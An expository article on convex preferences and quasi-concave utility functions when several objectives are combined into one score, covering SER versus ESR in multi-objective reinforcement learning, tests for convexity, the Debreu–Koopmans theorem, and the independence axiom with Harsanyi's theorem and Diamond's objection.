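# Convex preferences over mixtures when several objectives are combined into one utility or reward

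## Mixtures of options and what is being averaged

In economics and decision theory, a person has convex preferences when they rank a mixture of two options at least as high as the worse of the two. In the textbook example, someone with convex preferences who likes a basket of bread exactly as much as a basket of cheese will like a basket with half of each at least as much. The question of how mixtures rank also comes up whenever someone combines several objectives into one score. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose operator has to weigh irrigation and hydropower against the risk of flooding. Any formula that combines these into one number also determines how a compromise between two plans for the dam ranks against the plans themselves.

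### Objective vectors, preferences and utility

An objective vector lists how much an option delivers on each objective. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, describe a small gym in an apartment building where one resident, an athlete, cares about cardiovascular fitness and strength. If a neighbour is always on the treadmill, a session of running is worth A = (4, 1) to the athlete, which means four units of fitness and one of strength, and a session of lifting weights is worth B = (1, 4). The units are invented. A and B are pure options, meaning the athlete can choose either one with certainty and without mixing in the other.

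Neither vector is higher on both objectives, so the amounts alone do not determine which session is better. That depends on the person's preference, which is their ranking of the options. By convention, P ≿ Q means "P is at least as good as Q", P ≻ Q means "P is strictly better than Q", and P ~ Q means indifference, where each is at least as good as the other.

A utility function expresses such a ranking by giving each objective vector one number, with higher numbers for vectors the person prefers. Some rankings have no utility function. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) cites the lexicographic order, in which the smallest gain on the most important objective outweighs any loss on the others. Röpke and colleagues suppose that the athlete wants a balanced routine and give the utility function u(x, y) = x × y, where x is fitness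 and y is strength. A then scores 4 × 1 = 4 and B scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the athlete is indifferent between them.

### Convex preferences in symbols

Take two vectors P and Q and a share t between 0 and 1. The weighted average tP + (1 − t)Q combines the share t of every amount in P with the share 1 − t of every amount in Q. With t = ½, A and B average to (2.5, 2.5). Preferences are convex when, for all P, Q and R and every such t,

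if P ≿ R and Q ≿ R, then tP + (1 − t)Q ≿ R.

Putting the worse of P and Q in the place of R gives back the definition in words. Preferences are strictly convex when a mixture of two different, equally good options beats both of them:

if P ~ Q and P ≠ Q, then tP + (1 − t)Q ≻ P whenever 0 < t < 1.

The athlete's preferences are strictly convex between A and B. A share t of A and 1 − t of B averages to (1 + 3t, 4 − 3t), and the product of these two amounts, which is the athlete's utility, is 4 + 9t(1 − t). Utility is 4 at either end, higher everywhere in between, and 6.25 at the midpoint.

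It is just as coherent to dislike mixtures. Someone who does never ranks a mixture above the better of the two options in it, and in the strict case ranks a mixture of two equally good options below both. The utility function x² + y², which Röpke and colleagues use for a different game, represents the strict case. It gives A and B a score of 17 each, but gives (2.5, 2.5) only 12.5. The plain sum x + y gives all three a score of 5, and the preferences it represents are convex but not strictly convex. A utility function represents convex preferences exactly when it is quasi-concave, meaning that its value at a mixture is never below the lower of its values at the two options being mixed.

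### An average, a coin flip and a rota

The definition adds vectors together, and several quite different things in the world can correspond to the result.

An averaged outcome delivers the weighted average with certainty. If the gym ran a combined class worth exactly (2.5, 2.5), the athlete would get 2.5 of each objective from every class. But having A and B available does not mean that such a class is available, and a session split between treadmill and weights could be worth less than (2.5, 2.5) if changing equipment uses up part of the hour.

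A lottery delivers one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. An athlete who tosses a coin to choose between running and lifting gets either (4, 1) or (1, 4). The average, (2.5, 2.5), describes the coin toss as a whole; no single session produces it.

A policy is a rule for choosing what an agent does in each situation, possibly at random. One policy for the athlete is to alternate daily between running and lifting. No single day is balanced, but the average is exactly (2.5, 2.5) after every second session. Another policy is to choose by coin toss before each session, in which case the average comes close to (2.5, 2.5) only as the sessions accumulate.

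Convexity can also be defined for lotteries, if P, Q and R stand for lotteries and tP + (1 − t)Q for the lottery that leads to P with probability t and to Q otherwise. This is a separate claim about a person's preferences from convexity over combined options, because the athlete may be keen on the combined class and see no point in the coin toss.

### Averaging first or scoring first

We can calculate a value for the coin toss in either of two orders. Let X be the objective vector that an option happens to deliver, and let E denote the probability-weighted average.

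- The utility of the average is u(E[X]): average the vectors, then apply the utility function. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where programs learn policies from several reward signals at once, call this scalarised expected returns, or SER.
- The average of the utilities is E[u(X)]: apply the utility function to each outcome, then average. Their name for it is expected scalarised returns, or ESR.

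For the coin toss, SER gives u(2.5, 2.5) = 6.25. ESR gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4, the same as a pure option. The table scores each training method one session at a time.

| Option | What a session delivers | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | (4, 1), or (1, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Combined class | (2.5, 2.5) | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Coin toss | (4, 1) or (1, 4), even odds | 4 | 6.25 |
| Alternating days | (4, 1) and (1, 4) in turn | 4 | 6.25 |

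Under linear weighting, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results, the two orders always agree. With other utility functions they can differ enough to reverse a choice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) compares an even gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3) with a sure (1, 1), again multiplying the two objectives. The gamble averages (1.5, 1.5). Ignoring the paper's discounting of later rewards, which scales both options alike, the gamble's utility under SER is 2.25 and the sure option's is 1. Under ESR the sure option is better, because its utility is still 1 while the gamble's is 0, since each of the gamble's outcomes contains a zero.

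The two orders also make different demands on the utility function. SER uses only the ranking of vectors, so replacing x × y by its square root changes no SER comparison. ESR also uses the sizes of the utilities. Consider a choice between even odds of (3, 3) and (0, 0), and A for certain. With x × y, ESR gives the lottery 4.5 and A 4. With the square root, it gives the lottery 1.5 and A 2, so the choice flips, although both functions rank sure outcomes identically. Using ESR therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. SER has the awkward requirement that someone judge vectors such as (2.5, 2.5), which may never occur in any single session. In Rodriguez-Soto's formal definition, the domain of a utility function must cover the averages as well as the possible outcomes.

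Under ESR, a coin toss between two equally good options is also no better than either option, because its value is the average of two equal numbers. This reflects the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers.

### When each criterion fits

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that ESR suits tasks where the outcome of each episode (one complete run of a policy) matters, and SER suits tasks where the average over many episodes matters. In an example from *It's a matter of timescale* by Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), SER fits a company that edits thousands of videos a day because the company cares about average power use, throughput and latency. Röpke and colleagues likewise assign SER to the athlete, who is keeping up a long training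 schedule, and ESR to the neighbour, who only drops in for an occasional run and wants each workout to be good.

For the same activity, either the average outcome or each individual outcome can matter, depending on the circumstances. Hayes and colleagues imagine a commuter choosing a daily route. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time, and a route with a good average arrival time can still be a bad choice.

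Medical treatment is the standard case for ESR, because a patient may have only one chance to choose. Repetition alone does not justify SER, even when a hospital applies one treatment policy to thousands of patients. The policy might give one patient strong relief with heavy side effects and the next mild side effects with little relief. Roijers and colleagues point out that the average over patients may look excellent while each patient has reason to complain. On their account, SER fits when the results accumulate, for instance because the same person uses the policy every time. This seems better than a rule based only on the number of runs, which matters only if someone receives the total.

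Researchers do not always follow this rule. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning and ESR is more common in game theory. In 2026, Rodriguez-Soto still described ESR as understudied in reinforcement learning. The question of order also arises without a learning agent. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats SER and ESR as special cases of a wider choice about whether to summarise the uncertain results before or after combining the objectives. The summary can be an average or another measure of risk.

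### A few runs, and several timescales

Many situations fall between a single run and endless repetition. Suppose the athlete tosses a coin before each of n sessions, then multiplies the average x by the average y over all n. The expected utility is 4 + 2.25 × (n − 1)/n, which is 4 for one session, 5.125 for two, 5.5 for three and about 6.03 for ten. It approaches 6.25 without reaching it, whereas alternating days reaches 6.25 with certainty after two sessions. So for a short series, tossing a coin and alternating days are different mixtures, even though they have the same score in the table above.

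The calculation also shows that ESR depends on what counts as one outcome. Alternating scores 4 if the outcome is a session, but if it is two weeks of training, alternating scores 6.25 under ESR as well. Mertens and colleagues treat the whole question as one of timescale, and they include a scale shorter than a run, where utility applies to each step. They give the example of a car that hits things, since many gentle bumps do not add up to the injuries of one hard crash.

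More than one timescale can matter in the same problem. Doctors spread radiation therapy over many sessions to limit damage to surrounding organs, but the total dose must still be enough to kill the tumour. Mertens and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of timescale in a small simulation. Three workers of differing skill share three toxic tasks over a 30-day month, and less skilled workers receive a higher dose from the same task. The policy trained under ESR rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near the threshold, though it sometimes broke the daily limit. The policy trained under SER protected the two more skilled workers by rotating them, at the third's expense. A policy trained on the daily, monthly and long-run limits together assigned the least skilled worker to the worst task even more often.

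The simulation is a proof of concept with three random seeds per method. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms. The utility function does explain the sacrifice, because it is nearly flat for a worker far above the threshold, and a further dose to that worker barely lowers the total score.

Anyone who combines objectives therefore has to decide, before choosing a formula, what a mixture will deliver and to whom. An athlete with one session left before a fitness test will get either A or B from the coin toss, and should score the toss at 4. If the athlete has a whole season ahead and only the season's average matters, tossing the same coin every day is worth close to 6.25.

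## Testing whether a utility function gives convex preferences

A mixture here is a weighted average of two outcomes, not a lottery between them. The athlete's two sessions, A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4), show that x² + y² does not represent convex preferences, because their average, (2.5, 2.5), scores lower than either session. Under x × y the average scores higher than either, but that result covers only this pair. Establishing convexity requires showing that no mixture of any two vectors, at any weights, scores below both.

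### The equivalence with quasi-concavity

The upper set of a vector R is the set of all vectors that are at least as good as R. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Preferences are convex exactly when every upper set is convex.

Now let u be a utility function for these preferences.

- Suppose the preferences are convex, and let Q be whichever of P and Q has the lower utility. Both vectors are in the upper set of Q. Since that set is convex, it also contains every mixture of the two, so no mixture has utility below u(Q). Hence u is quasi-concave.
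- Suppose u is quasi-concave, and let P and Q be in the upper set of R. A mixture has at least the lower of the two utilities u(P) and u(Q), and both are at least u(R). The mixture is therefore in the upper set as well, and the preferences are convex.

Quah and Tang (2025), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, list another equivalent condition, that no mixture of the options in any finite menu is worse than the worst option on that menu. Checking mixtures of two vectors therefore also covers mixtures of three or more.

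### Convex preferences without a utility function

Convexity is a property of the ranking, so it can hold even when no utility function represents that ranking. One example is the lexicographic order, which uses the second objective only to break ties on the first. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that this order is convex. Suppose P ≿ Q. If P has more of the first objective than Q, so does any mixture that includes some of P, and the mixture is therefore preferred to Q. If P and Q tie on the first objective, every mixture ties with them on it and has at least as much of the second objective as Q.

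No utility function u can represent this order. For each amount x of the first objective, (x, 2) is preferred to (x, 1), so u(x, 2) would have to be greater than u(x, 1), leaving a gap between the two values. The gaps for different x could not overlap, because the option with more of the first objective is always preferred. Every gap would contain a rational number, so each real x would have its own rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

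A utility function can represent lexicographic preferences when the set of options is finite. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The cinema has 2,000 seats, and numbering them from worst to best gives a utility function. Similarly, if objectives x and y both take whole-number values from 0 to 99, 100x + y reproduces the lexicographic order that puts x first. In practice, measurements have finite precision and a limited range, so a designer who wants strict priorities can still express them as a utility function.

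### Quasi-concave functions that are not concave

A function is concave if its value at a mixture is never below the weighted average of its values at the two ends:

u(tP + (1 − t)Q) ≥ t u(P) + (1 − t) u(Q).

A weighted average of two numbers is never below the lower one, so every concave function is quasi-concave. Some quasi-concave functions, such as x × y, are not concave. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) score 1 and 9, and their sure average, (2, 2), scores 4. A coin flip between (1, 1) and (3, 3) has an average utility of 5. The sure average scores above the worse of the two vectors, as quasi-concavity requires, but below the coin flip, so the function is not concave.

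Quasi-concavity therefore compares the sure average with the pure options, while concavity compares it with the coin flip. Someone who uses x × y under ESR prefers the coin flip to a sure (2, 2) but still has convex preferences over sure vectors. If they use the square root of x × y instead, the pure options score 1 and 3, and the sure average and the coin flip both score 2, so they are indifferent between the average and the flip.

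Osborne and Rubinstein make the same point with the smaller of two amounts, min{x, y}, which is concave, but whose square represents the same convex preferences without being concave. More generally, Lara (2026) notes in *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications* that raising such a minimum to any positive power gives a quasi-concave function, which is concave only for powers up to 1.

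In all these cases some relabelling of the scores is concave, but some convex preferences have no concave representation. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer who cares only about the first good until she has more than 10 units of it, and from then on only about the second. Her utility is x up to that point and 11 + y beyond it. Each of her upper sets is either everything to the right of a vertical line or the part of that region above some height, so her preferences are convex. But her preferences jump as x passes 10. She ranks (10, 100) below (11, 1) but (10.001, 100) above it. A concave function cannot jump in the interior of its domain, so none can represent her preferences. Concavity of the utility function is therefore sufficient but not necessary for convex preferences.

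### Drawing, differentiating and searching

With two objectives, the easiest test is to draw a curve through all the vectors with the same utility and shade the side with higher utility. For preferences to be convex, the shaded region, including the curve, must contain the straight segment between any two of its points. For x × y = 4, the curve runs from B = (1, 4) through (2, 2) to A = (4, 1), bending towards the origin, and the segment from A to B lies in the shaded region. For x² + y² = 17, the curve is an arc of a circle bending away from the origin, and the same segment passes through the unshaded region inside the circle. With three or more objectives, the test can be applied to slices in which all but two amounts are fixed. Failure in any slice disproves convexity, but passing in every slice does not prove it, because a failure may appear only when three amounts change together.

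The table applies these ideas to several functions.

| Function | Score of A and of B | Score of (2.5, 2.5) | Convex preferences? | Concave function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| x × y | 4 | 6.25 | Yes | No |
| √(x × y) | 2 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| min{x, y} | 1 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| max{x, y} | 4 | 2.5 | No | No |
| x² + y² | 17 | 12.5 | No | No |

If a utility function u is smooth, its slopes show whether preferences are convex. The rate of substitution is the amount of y someone would give up, per unit of x, to get a little more x and keep the same utility. It equals the slope of u in x divided by its slope in y. If more of each objective is always better, preferences over two objectives are convex exactly when this rate never rises as x increases along a curve of equal utility. For x × y, the rate is y/x, which falls along the curve through A and B from 4 at (1,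 4) to 1 at (2, 2) and ¼ at (4, 1). For x² + y², the rate is x/y, which rises.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove a version that needs no calculus. Suppose a consumer is indifferent between (10, 10), (11, 10 − β) and (12, 10 − β − γ). She gives up β of the second good for an eleventh unit of the first, and then γ for a twelfth. If γ were larger than β, the average of the two outer bundles, (11, 10 − ½(β + γ)), would have less of the second good than the middle bundle, (11, 10 − β), and would therefore be worse. But convexity requires the average to be at least as good as the outer bundles, and therefore at least as good as the middle one, so γ cannot be larger than β.

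With more than two objectives, comparing them two at a time is not enough. The general test uses the second derivative of u along each direction in which u does not change to first order. If the gradient of u is never zero, u is quasi-concave exactly when none of these second derivatives is positive. For the product xy, the direction at (x, y) is (x, −y), and the second derivative along it is −2xy, which is negative for positive amounts. For x² + y², the direction is (y, −x), and the second derivative is 2(x² + y²), which is positive.

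If a function is too complicated to differentiate, a program can draw two vectors and a share t at random and check whether the mixture scores below both vectors. One such case disproves convexity. Finding none in a million draws does not prove it, because the program may have missed the vectors that violate it. In the gym game of Röpke and colleagues, the neighbour's utility function is x² + y. This function rises steadily from 5 to 17 on the segment from B to A, so testing mixtures of those two vectors reveals no violation. But (1, 4) and (2, 1) both score 5, and the vector halfway between them scores 4.75.

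If a continuous function fails the test, it fails for some pair of vectors with equal utility, so it makes sense to search among such pairs. The program should also ignore tiny shortfalls, because rounding can make an exact tie look like a failure. Under x + y, for example, any mixture of two equally good vectors has exactly the same utility as they do.

### Testing comparisons instead of a formula

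Convexity can sometimes be tested without a formula for the utility function, using only a record of what someone prefers. Suppose the athlete tells a coach that A and B are each better than the combined class worth (2.5, 2.5). No convex preference fits both statements, because convexity requires the combined class to be at least as good as the worse of A and B. Either statement alone is compatible with convexity.

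Quah and Tang's procedure for longer records starts with a menu of options and collects all their mixtures. It adds every option that the person has rated at least as high as something already in the collection, then adds all mixtures of what is now there, and repeats both steps. If preferences are convex, everything in the collection is at least as good as the worst option on the menu, so at least one option on the menu must not have been ranked strictly above anything in the collection. If this holds for every finite menu made up of options that the person has strictly preferred to something, a convex preference fits the record. With 20 such options there are more than a million menus, but Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 20 checks.

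Some kinds of choice data can never show that preferences are not convex. Quah and Tang cite a 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about shoppers who choose from a finite number of budgets, each with fixed prices. If a shopper's choices are consistent with rational preferences, they are also consistent with convex ones. For instance, a shopper with the utility function x² + y² spends everything on the cheaper good, and so does a shopper with the utility function x + y. Distinguishing the two requires a set of options that includes a mixture but excludes spending the whole budget on one good.

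### What survives rescaling and addition

Applying an increasing function, such as a square root or a logarithm, to the total score doesn't change the upper sets, so it preserves quasi-concavity but not necessarily concavity.

Rescaling one objective before combining it with the others is riskier, because it can change which vector counts as the average. Converting kilometres to miles is harmless, since the average of two distances is the same distance in either unit. But the average fuel economy of two cars depends on whether it is measured in kilometres per litre or litres per kilometre. Halfway between 10 and 20 kilometres per litre is 15. In litres per kilometre, the same two cars are at 0.1 and 0.05, and halfway between them is 0.075, or about 13.3 kilometres per litre. An apparent dislike of mixtures can therefore depend on the scale used for each objective.

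Squaring x in x + y gives x² + y, the neighbour's utility function, which does not give convex preferences. Squaring x in x × y preserves quasi-concavity for positive amounts, because the logarithm of x² × y, 2 log x + log y, is concave. If u is quasi-concave and rises with every objective, replacing each amount with an increasing concave function of it, such as its square root, also preserves quasi-concavity. Rescaling a mixture gives at least as much of every objective as mixing the rescaled amounts, so it gives at least as much utility.

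The minimum of several quasi-concave functions is also quasi-concave, because it reaches a given level only where every function does, and the intersection of convex sets is convex. The maximum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave, as max{x, y} in the table shows.

Designers most often combine objectives by adding them, but addition does not preserve quasi-concavity. Any increasing function of a single amount is quasi-concave, since the average of two amounts lies between them. So x² and y² are each quasi-concave for non-negative amounts, but their sum is not. A sum of concave functions is concave, and therefore quasi-concave.

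### The Debreu–Koopmans theorem

Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1982 that if a utility function that is a sum of components, u = f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ), is quasi-concave, then at most one component is not concave. If there is such a component, all the others must satisfy a strict form of concavity. This holds when no component is constant and the objectives can vary independently, each over an open interval. Under the same conditions, quasi-concavity of u also implies that every component is continuous.

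With two smooth, increasing components f(x) and g(y), the result follows from the second-derivative test. The level direction is (g′, −f′), and the test reduces to

f″/(f′)² + g″/(g′)² ≤ 0.

If neither f nor g is concave, f″ is positive at some amount x and g″ is positive at some amount y. The left-hand side is then positive at the vector (x, y), so the test fails. This argument relies on the objectives being independent, because (x, y) has to be a possible vector. If the only possible vectors lay on the line x = y, even x² + y² would pass, because it increases along that line.

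The inequality also shows how concave one component must be to offset another that is not concave. In x² + log y the first term is 1/(2x²) and the second is −1, so preferences are convex only where x is at least about 0.71. Below that, for example, the vectors (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.7) both score about 0, but their average, (0.3, 0.85), scores about −0.07. In x² + y the second term is 0, so it cannot offset the first, and the inequality fails everywhere.

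Having only one non-concave component is necessary for convex preferences but not sufficient. In Lara's example, with the sign reversed to make it a utility function, any non-zero amount of x lowers utility by 1, and y lowers it by y². The vectors (0, 1) and (0.1, 0) each have utility −1, but the vector halfway between them has utility −1.25, because it loses the full 1 for x and another 0.25 for y.

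By the theorem, some natural scoring rules do not give convex preferences. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, value is concave for gains and convex for losses. Suppose a loss of z on either of two objectives has a value of −2√z, and the total is the sum. A loss of 4 on either objective alone then scores −4, but a loss of 2 on each, the even mixture of those two outcomes, scores about −5.7. Convexity also fails for any additive score in which progress on at least two objectives adds little at first and more as the target comes closer.

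Lara regards the restriction as severe, for example when a social welfare function adds up the utilities of many people, and proves that the sum still has a weaker property. In terms of utility, if each component is quasi-concave and has a maximum, then mixing any vector with the best one never lowers the total. This is useful where the best amount is somewhere in the middle of each scale, as with a target temperature and a target humidity. Where more is always better, however, the result adds nothing, because the best vector has the maximum on every objective and mixing any other vector with it raises every amount that is not already at its maximum.

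### Convexity from a list of criteria

Every test so far averages amounts. Often options come only with rankings and can't be averaged, as with job candidates. Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, define convexity for such cases. They start with a list of criteria, each of which ranks all the options. A preference is convex with respect to the list if the following holds for any two options a and b. If for every criterion there is an option that is no better than b on that criterion and that the person finds at least as good as a, then the person finds b at least as good as a.

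Suppose a department is choosing among three candidates. The researcher is the best at research and the worst at teaching, the teacher is the reverse, and the all-rounder is second at both. Let a be whichever specialist the department likes less, so that it finds both specialists at least as good as a. The teacher is worse than the all-rounder at research, and the researcher is worse than the all-rounder at teaching. If the department's preferences are convex, it must therefore find the all-rounder at least as good as a. The all-rounder takes the place of the mixture, and this comparison doesn't require knowing whether second place is closer to first or to last.

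Richter and Rubinstein show that when there are finitely many options and the criteria have no ties, every convex preference can be built from the bottom up. The first option placed must come last on at least one criterion. Each later option must come last on at least one criterion among the options that remain, and it is ranked level with or above the option placed before it. The all-rounder comes last on neither criterion, so it cannot be placed first, but once either specialist has been placed, the all-rounder is last on one criterion and may go next. Of the six possible rankings without ties, the four that do not put the all-rounder at the bottom are convex.

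Any such ranking also has a utility function that takes the minimum of one score per criterion. Suppose the department ranks the all-rounder first, the teacher second and the researcher last. The researcher can score 4 for research and 1 for teaching, the all-rounder 3 and 3, and the teacher 2 and 4. These scores preserve the order of the three people on each criterion, and their minimums of 1, 3 and 2 reproduce the department's ranking. Because the scores were chosen to fit the ranking, they are not evidence that the department judges people by their weaker side.

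If the options are objective vectors and the list of criteria contains every linear weighting, then for continuous preferences the definition is equivalent to the standard one. A shorter list makes the definition more demanding. Suppose the athlete's only criteria are more fitness and more strength, and a poor session is worth (1.5, 1.5). B has less fitness than this session and A has less strength, so the athlete would have to find the session at least as good as the worse of A and B. Under x × y it scores 2.25, while A and B each score 4, so preferences that are convex in the standard sense fail this version. Richter and Rubinstein prove that if a continuous preference is convex under these two criteria and more of both is better, it must have a utility function of the form min{f(x), g(y)}, where f and g are increasing.

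Addition can also break convexity when the criteria are different people's rankings. Richter and Rubinstein (2017) note in *Convex Preferences*, a preprint of the same work, that the Borda rule, which gives points for each position and adds them up, need not produce a convex ranking. Suppose three interviewers rank four candidates, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Their rankings, from first to last, are R, S, M, T; S, T, M, R; and T, R, M, S. R, S and T get 5 points each and M gets 3, so M comes last overall although no interviewer ranked M last.

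## Whether randomising between options can be strictly better

An athlete who likes running and lifting weights equally can let a coin decide between them. This mixture is a lottery over the two sessions, not an average of them. The toss can be strictly better than either session only if the athlete's preferences violate the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportions leaves their ranking unchanged.

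### What the independence axiom implies

Suppose P ~ Q. Keep the share t of each and fill the remaining 1 − t with Q. P becomes tP + (1 − t)Q, while Q stays as it was, because a lottery between Q and Q is just Q. By the axiom, the results must still tie:

tP + (1 − t)Q ~ Q.

If P ≻ Q, mixing both options with Q as before gives tP + (1 − t)Q ≻ Q. Mixing both with P instead gives P ≻ tP + (1 − t)Q. A lottery over two options therefore ranks between them, or equal to both if they tie. Preferences that obey the axiom are convex over lotteries but never strictly convex.

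Someone who ranks a coin toss between two equally good options strictly above or below both of them violates the independence axiom, because mixing each option with one of them turns a tie into a strict preference. SER, the utility of the average, can violate the axiom in either direction. It ranks the toss between A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4) above both options with x × y, and below both with x² + y². ESR, the average of the utilities, always obeys the axiom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed the converse, that if a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries obeys independence, some utility function reproduces it through average utilities. Economists call such rankings expected-utility preferences.

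Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, interprets the axiom as the irrelevance of unrealised alternatives. If the coin toss selects running, the alternative it could have selected doesn't affect how good running is. This reasoning doesn't apply to averaged outcomes. Epstein and Segal (1992) point out in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that someone who likes a bottle of red wine and a steak equally may still care how much of each they get, because they will consume both, whereas a lottery would give them only one.

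### Betweenness

The derivation above used the independence axiom only with P or Q as the third lottery. The betweenness axiom keeps only those cases. If P ≻ Q, every lottery over the two must rank strictly between them, and if P ~ Q, every such lottery must tie with both. The economist Chew Soo Hong proposed a theory of this kind in 1983, and Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, characterised the preferences that result when betweenness replaces independence.

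Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, plot lotteries over prizes of $2, $10 and $30 in a triangle. The horizontal axis is the probability of $2, the vertical axis is the probability of $30, and the remaining probability goes to $10. Each corner is a certain prize, with $10 at the bottom left, $2 at the bottom right and $30 at the top. Lotteries improve towards the top left, and a mixture of two lotteries lies on the line segment between them.

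Under expected utility, the lines of equal preference are straight and parallel. If the three prizes have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, every line has a slope of 1, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of $30 always offsets a one-point increase in the chance of $2. Betweenness also makes the lines straight, because someone who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them, but the lines can have different slopes.

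In Dekel's representation, the utility of a prize may depend on the value v of the whole lottery. Suppose $2 has utility 0, $30 has utility 1, and $10 has utility 0.4 + 0.2v. Writing m for the probability of $10 and h for the probability of $30, v solves

h + m(0.4 + 0.2v) = v, which gives v = (h + 0.4m)/(1 − 0.2m).

The slopes now run from 2/3 near the worst corner to 3/2 near the best. A person with these preferences values $10 for certain at 0.5 and a 45% chance of $30 (otherwise $2) at 0.45, so she takes the certain $10. If each option is instead offered with only a 10% probability, and she gets $2 otherwise, her choice reverses. A 10% chance of $10 is worth about 0.041 and a 4.5% chance of $30 is worth 0.045, so she takes the riskier option. This reversal is a version of the paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. It violates independence but is consistent with betweenness.

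She still gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose. She values a 50% chance of $30 at 0.5, the same as the certain $10, and every mixture of the two also comes to 0.5. To strictly prefer the toss, as most of Feldman and Rehbeck's subjects did in at least some choices, a person must have preferences that violate betweenness as well as independence. Her indifference curves must then bend so that the straight segment between two points on the same curve passes through lotteries she prefers to both.

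Dekel gives two reasons for keeping the betweenness axiom. If a player in a game strictly dislikes mixtures, a mixed strategy is worse for her than one of the pure strategies in it, and the game may have no equilibrium. If she strictly likes mixtures, she may not carry out her own plans, which is also a problem in the dispute over fair lotteries.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

When several objectives feed into one ranking, independence also restricts how they can combine. The economist John Harsanyi showed this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where the objectives are the welfare of different people. Pitis applies the same result to the competing interests of one agent. The theorem has three assumptions:

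- Each objective ranks lotteries by expected utility. Call these expected utilities V₁, …, Vₙ.
- The combined preference also ranks lotteries by expected utility, V.
- If every objective is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined preference. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Then there are fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that

V = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ.

Harsanyi's proof was incomplete, according to Epstein and Segal, but the idea is simple. By Pareto indifference, V depends only on the list (V₁, …, Vₙ). Because V and each Vᵢ are expected utilities, mixing two lotteries takes a weighted average of their lists and the same weighted average of their V values. V must therefore be a weighted sum of the Vᵢ plus a constant.

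The athlete's x × y violates a different assumption under ESR than under SER. Suppose the fitness objective ranks lotteries by average fitness, and the strength objective ranks them by average strength. The coin toss between A and B has the same averages as the combined class, which is worth a sure (2.5, 2.5), so each objective ranks the two equally. ESR ranks the class above the toss, which violates Pareto indifference. SER ranks them equally, but it also ranks the toss above both A and B, so the combined preference does not maximise expected utility. Only a weighted sum of x and y would meet all three assumptions.

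The sum is linear in the objectives' utilities, but those utilities need not be linear in the amounts of fitness and strength. If the utilities are log x and log y, then log x + log y under ESR meets all the assumptions and ranks sure vectors in the same order as x × y. The combined class now beats the toss on each objective as well as on the sum, because a sure 2.5 has a higher expected log utility than even odds of 4 and 1. This gives the designer a preference for balanced outcomes, but the toss is still no better than A or B.

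Pareto indifference alone doesn't determine whether the weights are positive or negative. Pitis deliberately uses this weak condition so that the combined preference can give a sociopath's wishes negative weight. Positive weights follow from a stronger condition, that the combined preference favours a lottery whenever at least one objective favours it and none opposes it. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes, and its conclusion can fail if they don't.

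### Diamond's objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article, Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption. In his example, a planner has one indivisible good and two people whose claims she considers equal. Bradley and Stefánsson call them Robbie and Bobbie in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Giving the good to Robbie is the outcome (1, 0), and giving it to Bobbie is (0, 1). If the planner is indifferent between these and obeys independence, a fair coin toss is exactly as good as giving the good to Robbie. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

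Courts have taken the same view. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, because only a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. His point about partiality doesn't conflict with independence. If an official would otherwise favour his friends, a lottery changes who is likely to get the good, and a utilitarian can value it for that reason. Diamond's argument has to rest on the equal footing, because his planner is already impartial.

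Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference for the toss by treating chances as goods in their own right. If a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, giving two people a half-chance each is worth more than giving one of them the good for certain and the other nothing. One way to reconcile this with independence is to count "Robbie gets it after a fair toss" and "Robbie gets it without a toss" as different outcomes. The toss is then no longer a mixture of the two original awards, so the axiom does not apply to the comparison. But if we can redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference appears to violate the axiom, the axiom rules out very little.

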